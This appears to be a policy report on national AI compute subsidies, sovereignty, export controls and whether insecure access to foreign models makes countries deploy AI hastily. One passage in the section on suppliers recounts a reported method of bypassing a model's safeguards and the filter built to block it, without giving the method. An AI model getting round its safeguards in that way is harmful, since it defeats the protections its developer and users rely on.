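Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that India's subsidy mostly gave developers compute a few years sooner, because compute was always going to get cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer who waits two years needs an eighth of the compute for the same performance. A country can therefore usually afford to copy last year's model, but the leading models will have improved by then, so copying doesn't let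 it catch up.

A government that fears a rival may want a few years of speed, but one that only wants good software for its tax offices might get more from spending the same money on data or staff than on compute. Sahdev cites an estimate that more than 40% of the IndiaAI budget goes to compute.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

European countries have pooled their money for longer. EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers for the European Union and its partners, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, according to *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025). Researchers use the machines for free. Companies can apply too, if they agree to publish their results.

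In late 2024, EuroHPC began adding "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres that also support companies developing AI. It planned to have 15 by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple its AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves doubted that this would close the gap with the United States. The much larger gigafactories were still only planned in mid-2026.

Britain's AI Research Resource gives academics time on public machines based on the scientific merit of their projects. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and opened fully in July 2025. The government also cancelled a planned supercomputer that would have cost about £900 million, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and a year later promised up to £750 million for a replacement.

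The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a pilot that combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other help from companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves calculated in August 2025 that it provided about as much computing power as 5,000 H100s, which they thought was probably too little even for the country's researchers. The US therefore still rations compute to its universities, although it has more than any other country.

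| Programme | Size | Price to users | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000 GPUs on offer, 7,418 in use in early 2026 | At least 60% of the lowest bid | Government bodies, startups, researchers |
| EuroHPC | About €7 billion over seven years | Free for research | Researchers, public bodies, some companies |
| AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips in its largest machine | Awarded on merit | Academics |
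| NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 H100-equivalents in 2025 | Public machines and donated credits | Researchers, teachers, some small firms |

These programmes are small by the standards of a frontier developer. The GPUs in use in India, the NAIRR pilot and Isambard-AI total about 18,000. OpenAI's site in Abilene had more than five times as many in December 2025, and most of them were more powerful. In a comparison with India's plans, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that Meta planned to acquire 350,000 H100s in 2024.

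The programmes' budgets are also small compared with the cost of a large data centre. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. IndiaAI's five-year budget would pay for about 3% of one, and EuroHPC's seven-year budget for about a fifth.

A programme of this size could help Cormark run models in its clinics and train a few hundred engineers, but it would not make Brenland noticeably more equal to Ardia. If Brenland stayed just as hasty after such a subsidy, we would learn little about the effect of a large one.

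### Sharing compute across borders

EuroHPC is the most developed case of countries sharing compute. Thirty-two European countries take part, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and they pay half the cost while the EU budget covers the rest. Half the computing time is reserved for researchers in the European Union, and the member states control the other half. A small country can use a machine it could not have built alone, and it has a say in how the programme works because it helped to fund it.

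But Finland and Italy, which host two of the machines, were not close to a military race before they pooled their supercomputers. The arrangement shows that friendly countries can share compute for years without much trouble, but not whether sharing turns rivals into friends. Cormark and its neighbour could copy the rules on money and computing time, but the two governments would first have to trust each other with their work.

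Global proposals have less firm backing. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, a United Nations advisory body suggested a global fund for AI and a network of centres to build skills in poorer countries. The fund would collect money and contributions in kind, and the centres would offer training, data and compute. The United Nations has few chips of its own, so both ideas depend on what governments and companies choose to give. The declaration from the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi referred to a charter on wider access to AI resources, but the charter is voluntary and does not entitle any country to a set amount of compute.

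Private investors have promised more than donors. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, a World Bank paper, lists some of the largest projects in developing countries:

- Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion investment.
- Google has committed $15 billion to India.
- OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina.
- Kenya has attracted investments of more than a billion dollars in data centres.

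Of these, only the Armenian project has a stated number of chips, and they were still being installed when Lokshin wrote. A commitment or proposal can shrink or move to another country before anyone uses the compute. Kenya's domestic AI capacity remains small. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) compares AI infrastructure in several countries and finds that Kenya has only a fraction of the compute available in India or the United Arab Emirates.

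An investor who builds a data centre in Nairobi will sell its capacity to whoever pays most, and those customers may be foreign. Kenyan ministries would gain a nearby supplier, but not necessarily a cheaper one. Under India's plan to let its suppliers sell abroad, a Kenyan startup could rent an idle GPU in Mumbai, but it would pay the full commercial rate because the subsidy is for Indian users.

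### Why cheap electricity is not enough

Some poor countries have plenty of cheap electricity, so they might hope to sell compute instead of asking for it. A country that earned money from data centres would also have chips at home, and perhaps less reason to fear falling behind. Lokshin built a trade model to find out which countries could sell compute, and fitted it to data on 85 countries.

In Lokshin's model, the cost of producing compute in each country depends on its electricity, hardware and data centres. Buyers compare the delivered cost, which is higher for two reasons. Distance slows the connection, and Lokshin treats this delay as if part of the shipment were lost on the way. Buyers may also distrust the seller's government or laws, so they behave as if its compute cost more, by an amount Lokshin calls a sovereignty premium. Each country's capacity is limited, so the cheapest producer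 can't supply everyone.

The cost of producing compute differs by only 12–20% between countries, because hardware makes up about 90% of it and chips cost roughly the same everywhere. If a GPU-hour costs $1.50 and $1.35 of that is hardware, a country that halved all its other costs, including electricity, would save 7.5 cents, or 5%.

Borrowing can easily cost more than that. A local operator in a developing country may have to pay investors ten percentage points more a year than a large American cloud company does. Lokshin estimates that this adds 29 cents to the cost of each GPU-hour, about four times the difference in electricity costs among the 20 cheapest producers. As a rough check, ten extra points on a $30,000 chip come to $3,000 in the first year, or 34 cents an hour if the chip runs continuously.

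Distrust does even more damage. In Lokshin's model, several developing countries are among the cheapest producers when only costs are counted, but they lose almost all of their potential exports to rich countries once the sovereignty premium is included. A German hospital, for example, is unlikely to save a few cents an hour by sending patients' records to a country whose courts it doesn't trust.

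Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in the model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment of any developing countries, although their costs are only average. This pattern fits the model's explanation but does not prove it, since those three countries also have large markets and more engineers.

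If Ardia wanted Cormark to have its own compute, it could do more by guaranteeing Cormark's loans than by helping it build a dam. Cormark would gain even more by keeping its chips busy, because a chip loses value whether or not anyone uses it. In India, only 22% of committed GPUs were in use. If hardware makes up 90% of the cost, a chip that runs 22% of the time costs more than four times as much per useful hour as one that runs constantly, which would wipe out any advantage from cheap power.

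They also weaken the cost argument for putting subsidised chips inside Cormark. Compute from a neighbouring country would cost about the same, and several countries sharing one cluster could keep it busier, but Cormark would give up control over the machines.

### Safety conditions and safety research

India's programme gives little weight to safety when allocating compute. According to the Centre for Society and Policy, the committee that reviews large or subsidised requests considers how clear the project is, how important it is to the country, whether it serves a social good and how experienced the team is. An applicant could do well on all four criteria without explaining how it will test its system. Other laws may require tests, and a careful reviewer might ask about them under "social good", but the grant does not depend on them.

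The Takshashila Institution points out that the programme also does not require users to publish the models they build. The developers of the 20 models the programme supports keep the intellectual property. Outsiders can therefore examine a subsidised model only if its developer lets them.

The government may receive 1–2% of Sarvam in return for its grant, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission*. This would be a reasonable way for taxpayers to share in the profits. It would also give the government a small interest in Sarvam's commercial success, which could make officials less willing to delay a product that needs more tests.

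Buying five years of computing time in advance might have a similar effect. Until now, cloud companies have borne most of the loss from idle GPUs. Once the government has paid for the time, each unused hour wastes public money, which gives officials a reason to approve projects faster. They could do so by simplifying the paperwork or, less wisely, by asking fewer questions about what applicants plan to do.

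A safety condition on subsidised compute would cover more AI deployment now than it would have a few years ago. The consultant Singh interviewed estimated that training still takes about 80% of GPU-hours, but that more than 60% of startups asking for access now want to run models for customers, which means they are deploying AI or about to.

Governments have at least set aside some public compute for safety research. In 2023, Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to the AI Research Resource. The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024, and its first call for projects was for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Davies and Vipra list support for safety research as one strength of AI clusters that the state provides directly.

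India has put less money into safe and trusted AI. According to veda.ng, it receives roughly 0.2% of the IndiaAI budget, compared with 1% for overheads. Subbarao told Singh that he would start by giving safety and Indian-language researchers a basic amount of compute with very little paperwork. That would cost little, since most of the committed GPUs were idle.

A promise of priority access does not show how often safety researchers use the machine. Their work may also do nothing to make other countries less hasty to deploy AI. If researchers in Bristol find a better way to test medical models, Cormark's clinics benefit only if someone there learns the method and has time to apply it.

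### What the record can't show about haste

India's assessments do not show whether ministries deployed AI hastily. The parliamentary committee looked at spending, the letter to suppliers gave the number of GPUs, and ministers reported hours, projects and models. These figures could reveal waste, but they would not distinguish a ministry that tested its system for a year from one that skipped its tests.

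ANI reports that 11 national hackathons and innovation challenges led to 62 prototypes and 20 AI systems in use at public institutions. This count of finished systems is the closest thing to a measure of deployment. Contests can find useful ideas quickly, and the agencies may have tested the winning systems thoroughly before relying on them. To judge whether anyone was hasty, we would need to know how long the tests took, what the results were, and whether fear of falling behind shortened them.

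Even with that information, it would be hard to tell what effect the subsidised compute had. Governments give grants to capable teams, which may be more careful than others with or without a subsidy. Cheaper models also became available during the same years and could have caused a change in behaviour.

India has enough government projects to study the question further. Officials could ask each agency to write down its test plan before it learns whether it will get a subsidy, then check a year later whether it followed the plan. They could compare agencies that narrowly won a subsidy with those that narrowly missed one, since the two groups should be similar in most other ways. If the winners cut their trials short less often, access to compute would have made them more patient. If they just deployed sooner, the subsidy would have removed a compute shortage that was delaying them.

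Such a study would cover civilian agencies that get their chips from their own government, whereas Brenland's generals would get theirs from Ardia, which could stop supplying them.

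## Dependence on foreign providers and the demand for sovereignty

Access to foreign compute can make a country less hasty to deploy AI only if the country expects to keep that access. A supplier can withdraw an AI service suddenly, as users around the world learned in June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026).

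The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and goes only to selected organisations for cyber defence, returned more slowly, and American organisations got it first. At the start of June, the European Union's cybersecurity agency was about to receive Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Euronext reported that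 the big British banks still had no date for receiving it in July.

Nobody lost AI altogether, because Anthropic's other models kept working. But most foreign customers had done nothing to cause the order and could not have prevented it. A country whose access depends on its restraint can protect its supply by keeping its promises, but that would have protected no one in this case.

### Four kinds of control

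A country has sovereignty over AI to the extent that it can decide how people use AI on its territory and can keep using AI if a foreign supplier withdraws. This depends on where the data centres are, whose laws govern them, who owns the chips and the cloud, and who controls the model.

Cormark's police can guard a data centre in the country, and its government can stop anyone from shipping the chips away. But the company that runs the data centre may also have to obey a foreign government's order to hand over data or close an account. The owner of the chips and the cloud decides which customers go without when capacity is short. Whoever controls the model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, even if it runs on someone else's machines.

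| | Rented foreign cloud | Domestic data centre run by a foreign company | Downloaded model on domestic machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Usually abroad | Cormark | Cormark |
| Law | The supplier's country | Cormark and the supplier's country | Cormark, though foreign export rules may still cover the chips |
| Chips and cloud | The supplier | The supplier | Cormark |
| Model | Its developer | Usually its developer | Cormark controls its copy but not later versions |
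| If the supplier's government orders a cut-off | Service stops | Service probably stops | Service continues, but new chips may not arrive |

A domestic data centre would have given Cormark little protection in June, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever the machines were. Fable 5 also became unavailable on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services.

A downloaded model would have kept working, so it is the most secure form of access Cormark can afford. Its main weakness is that it becomes outdated. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* notes that open models are usually a generation behind the frontier, and that Chinese developers might stop publishing theirs once other countries depend on them. Cormark would also need to import new chips every few years.

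The European Union grades cloud services on a scale from 0 to 4. Bull, which sells computing systems and so has a commercial interest, explains the upper levels on its blog. At level 2, no foreign authority can access a customer's data without the customer knowing. At level 3, the service keeps running even if it loses a supplier from outside the EU, so a government that fears being cut off needs at least this level. Level 4 requires a European supply chain from chips to software. In the European Commission's first tender for such services, no provider reached level 4, and one consortium that partly used Google's cloud reached only level 2.

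### What "sovereign AI" products provide

Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell products that they market as AI sovereignty. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford study (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), reviewed these products and found that they give countries more control over some parts of their AI supply but "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence".

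Nvidia has led or supported what it calls AI factories in 25 countries. These are ready-made data centres for AI, and some can be running within 90 days. A national telecoms company often operates them, so the operator is subject to domestic law and the data stay in the country. But a country that later switched to another chipmaker would have to rewrite much of its software.

The three large cloud companies sell products with different degrees of separation from their ordinary services:

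| Who runs the cloud | Example | What the customer gains | What remains foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American company, with extra controls | Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud | The customer can keep the encryption keys, so Microsoft cannot read the data | The operator, which US authorities can still give orders to |
| A local partner | S3NS in France | Local staff and law protect the data | The technology, which comes from Google |
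| Local staff, on machines disconnected from the company's network | Google Distributed Cloud | The service can survive a disruption | The technology, and perhaps some hidden connections |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that, by promising this, the companies implicitly admit they could receive such an order.

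Many of these products are better at keeping data private than at keeping the service running. If Cormark's health ministry holds its own encryption keys, foreign officials can't read its patients' records, but they could still order the cloud company to stop processing them. Such a product might satisfy a privacy regulator but do little to reassure military officials worried about losing the service.

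OpenAI had 18 country projects in June 2026. It adapts its models to local languages and sometimes helps to build data centres, but its partners can't inspect or modify the underlying models. A country can also lose promised capacity without any government intervening, as when OpenAI chose to shelve its British data centre project.

Smaller companies offer alternatives, though few are fully domestic. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, plans to train a model on Australian data but relies on Nvidia's chips. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that governments should try to keep their options open, since almost none of them can achieve full independence.

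The study relies on public information about a few leading products, so it can't show how their contracts would work in a crisis. It also found benefits, as many local developers who had the lowest priority for chips now have access to them for the first time. A country can therefore gain compute and still be just as easy to cut off.

### How chip rules change the terms

Governments apply export controls to chips more often than to finished models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets these rules and has changed their direction several times, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts.

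| Date | What the US government did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Began expanding its controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| November 2023 | Required licences for Chinese companies' chips outside China as well | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce that rule | Looser |
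| January 2026 | Agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Required licences for large-scale remote access by Chinese companies, and for chips going to five more countries | Tighter |

According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS reminded exporters in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the looser policy of January 2026.

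The AI Diffusion Rule would have given the best models and the largest clusters to destinations that accepted safety and security measures, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026 without enforcing it, so nobody found out whether the offer would have made recipients more careful.

The November rule closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent chips they couldn't buy. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

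The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. This equals about 760 H100s, a small fraction of a frontier training cluster. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a large customer's computing across several sites.

The rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose Cormark buys 5,000 American chips for its hospitals, then wants to rent 2,000 idle ones to a Chinese company. It would need an American licence, even though it owns the chips and they are in its own territory. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

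BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt. An American cloud company can therefore bring chips into Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. This favours reliance on American providers, which gives Malaysia less control.

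The rule took effect three days after BIS filed it for public inspection. A government that plans to use its chips for five years can't know what rules will apply to replacements or upgrades. The reversals also make new access less reassuring, because a country that gains it this year has seen others lose it.

### Whether insecure access restarts the race

A country that can't trust its supplier may try to build its own capacity. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after Anthropic switched off its models, politicians across Europe called for the continent to develop its own models faster, and many pointed to the French developer Mistral. Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said the country's AI capability was the central question for national security.

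Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, had the reaction that best fits the fear of a new race. He criticised Britain's approach to regulation for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI capacity. His criticism directly links losing access to wanting less caution, but it is the opinion of one politician outside government.

Governments' actions are harder to interpret. On 3 June, nine days before the American order, the European Commission proposed tripling the EU's data centre capacity, so the order can't have caused that plan. The Commission has not settled how to pay for the estimated €422 billion of investment it wants over the next decade. Under the proposal, only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European sovereignty.

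In late June, while the American controls were still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that several European governments signed as well. Losing access evidently did not turn them away from the United States. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, which summarises a workshop held that month, concludes that countries seek AI sovereignty mainly to manage dependence. A country can do that by finding a second supplier, which needn't involve a race.

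In a more recent example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how Canada has given up a comprehensive AI law in favour of domestic capacity, narrower laws and coalitions with other countries. This might weaken Canada's safety checks, depending on what the narrower laws require.

A country can build more capacity without deploying AI hastily, and the risk of a cut-off can even make careful testing more attractive. In the earlier insurance example, a six-month trial cost Cormark $12 million in lost savings but avoided $15 million in expected losses.

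Suppose there is a 10% chance at the end of each month that Ardia withdraws the model for good. The trial then costs about $9.4 million in lost savings instead of $12 million, because a withdrawal could have ended the savings early anyway. If failures happen at launch, the trial avoids about $17.3 million in expected losses, because there is a 47% chance that Cormark never launches the system. Cormark would therefore run the trial even if it feared losing $5 million in contracts to a neighbour, which was enough to make it skip the trial before.

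In this example, insecure access mainly makes the system less valuable to Cormark, so Cormark may not adopt it. When the gains outlast the service, insecure access instead encourages hasty adoption. If Brenland's generals had access to a model for only six months and could use it to win a war, a six-month trial would use up their only chance, so they would have to deploy the model untested or not at all.

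A sudden withdrawal can also lead to careless deployment. If Cormark's clinics rely on a model that disappears on a Friday evening, they may replace it by Monday with one that nobody has tested on their patients. The clinics could avoid this by testing a second model in advance, perhaps one they have downloaded.

### When a supplier can hold users back

A supplier that can withdraw a service can also use that power to make people more careful. Before Fable 5 came back, Anthropic trained a new safety filter that blocks the reported method of bypassing its safeguards in more than 99% of cases. American government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. Users in other countries got the improved version automatically.

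It's less clear how much danger this prevented. The report that alarmed the government described software flaws that Fable 5 had found, but in Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic was a party to the dispute, so it had an interest in showing that its model had been safe. Still, the episode shows that a supplier can correct a rented model for everyone at once.

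Nobody can do this with a downloaded model. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice, each hospital running a copy has to learn of the problem and replace it. Downloaded models best protect Cormark from a foreign government, but they also give outsiders the least power to stop Cormark from using AI recklessly.

Even when a government rents a model, the supplier sees the requests and answers but not whether a ministry ran a trial before relying on them. The supplier also has less reason to act if the reckless user is its own government or an important customer. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for certain purposes, and in March 2026 the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk". Other developers may conclude that it is safer to agree to such uses.

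A supplier that cuts off a service also loses trust. More than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts asked the US government to lift the June restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, and leading critics said the order had pushed allies away. A government that expects such a reaction will probably use this power only against threats it considers serious, and an untested benefits system in Cormark is unlikely to be one.

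Brenland is more likely to respond to insecure access by building its own capacity. It has the engineers, and its generals would not want an air-defence system that Ardia could switch off. Ardia would restrain Brenland's civilian use of AI more than its military use, where haste would be most dangerous.

Cormark can't build frontier models, so it would more likely look for a second supplier or keep a downloaded model in reserve. Until it has either, Ardia can slow its deployment, but only if Ardia asks for evidence of testing. Ardia depends on no other country's models, so the only suppliers that could restrain its army are its own developers, whom its government can pressure.

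### Alignment, bargaining and pooling

Countries that can't build everything themselves can make their access more secure in several ways. One, described by Chatham House, is alignment, in which a country commits itself to the United States or China in return for guaranteed access. The United Arab Emirates did this from a strong position, using its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. Alignment is quick and gives a country the best models without the cost of developing them.

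Aligning with one superpower is risky because it may later become unwilling or unable to provide access. The June order covered all foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. An aligned country may also have to accept its partner's standards and lose access to the other bloc's technology. Chatham House suggests that countries with enough technical skill, such as Japan and Singapore, can instead use a mix of suppliers, though this takes a lot of expertise because the systems are incompatible, and it may make every supplier suspicious.

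Leicht argues that middle powers should bargain for secure imports. In his view, their attempts to build frontier models will almost certainly fail, and will do so slowly enough to waste years of money and attention. He wants governments to negotiate long-term agreements with foreign developers that cover their whole economies, and distinguishes three risks that these agreements should address:

| What the supplier might do | Leicht's remedies |
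|---|---|
| Raise prices or hold back its best version | Make it easy to switch between models |
| Move scarce compute to its own training runs or to customers at home | Use several suppliers in different places, and build some domestic compute |
| Stop the service altogether | Run vital systems on secure domestic machines, and keep a weaker model from an ally in reserve |

Leicht concedes that no country can fully escape the third risk. A contract with Anthropic would not have stopped the American order, because the company had to obey it. Good terms also depend on having something the supplier needs. Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines have that, but Cormark does not.

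Countries that adopt AI widely to gain bargaining power could become hasty in deploying it. A plan published by Forethought, a research organisation, recommends wide adoption to middle powers because the more they use AI, the more AI companies would lose by cutting them off. A government that followed this advice would want its ministries and firms to depend on frontier models as soon as possible, and a long trial would delay that. The plan also suggests that middle powers could press the United States and China to slow down, but acknowledges that a larger number of strong powers can make racing worse.

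Other writers want middle powers to pool their resources. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others share large training runs, compute and testing, while each country keeps control over how it deploys AI. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin School, 2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues go further and think such countries could build competitive frontier models together. They argue that a country without such models must choose between depending on foreign systems and falling behind by avoiding them. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

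Some pooling of compute is already happening. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pour peser davantage dans l'IA face aux États-Unis, l'Europe ouvre ses supercalculateurs* that the EU has given Canadian researchers and startups access to its supercomputers, including Jupiter in Germany. The EU and Canada together remain far behind the United States.

Money is a serious obstacle. Brookings estimates that even a joint effort focused on robotics and industry would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but that the most plausible sources could provide tens of billions. In July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories, with up to €10 billion in public money. Pooling also leaves countries dependent on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

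If a coalition reached the frontier, it would add another contender, which makes the race more dangerous in most of the models discussed earlier. Abecassis and colleagues want the coalition to specialise in reliable AI, which could make it more careful than existing competitors. The shared testing that Brookings proposes has a better chance of reducing haste, and countries could begin it without first building a frontier model.

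Subsidised access can also make dependence worse. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that benefit sharing is likely to concentrate power further, because the United States and China dominate AI and can use benefit sharing to compete for influence, much as countries do with foreign aid. They add that advocates may come to treat it as a way to reinforce American dominance. They compare it with global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They suggest that India might be able to demand better terms because it is a huge market for American AI companies.

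But turning down subsidised compute would not make Cormark independent, because it would still have to rent from Ardian companies at full price or use less AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij call for research into better arrangements but do not yet propose one. Their complaint matters for haste because a country that relies more on subsidised access has more to fear from losing it.

### Offers from the United States and China

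The US and China both want other countries to use their AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the US government promotes exports of chips, cloud services and models together as a "full stack". OpenAI presents its country projects as a democratic alternative to Chinese AI and works with the US government on them.

China competes mainly by releasing models that anyone can download. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) suggests that China may be doing this to take market share from American companies, because it has too few chips to control other countries by withholding them. In July 2026, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members.

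Kazakhstan joined the Chinese organisation and also signed up to Pax Silica. The United States may not tolerate membership of both for long. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter warning that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it. Brookings notes that the letter's wording is broad enough to cover a joint project by middle powers that does not involve China.

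Competition between suppliers probably makes recipient countries deploy AI sooner. It lowers prices and gives suppliers a reason to offer quick installation and free training. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. Faster deployment is not necessarily hasty, since the equipment may just arrive sooner. But cheaper compute also means Cormark gives up more savings while it waits, and a supplier that wants to show results before its rival does is unlikely to recommend waiting.

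A second supplier also makes a country more secure, since it can switch if the first one cuts it off. If Cormark tests a Chinese or European model alongside an American one, it has less to fear from another order like the one in June. If the suppliers demand exclusivity, Cormark loses that benefit but still faces pressure to launch quickly. It would have a data centre within 90 days and a sponsor eager to see the centre in use, when its six-month trial was only half finished.
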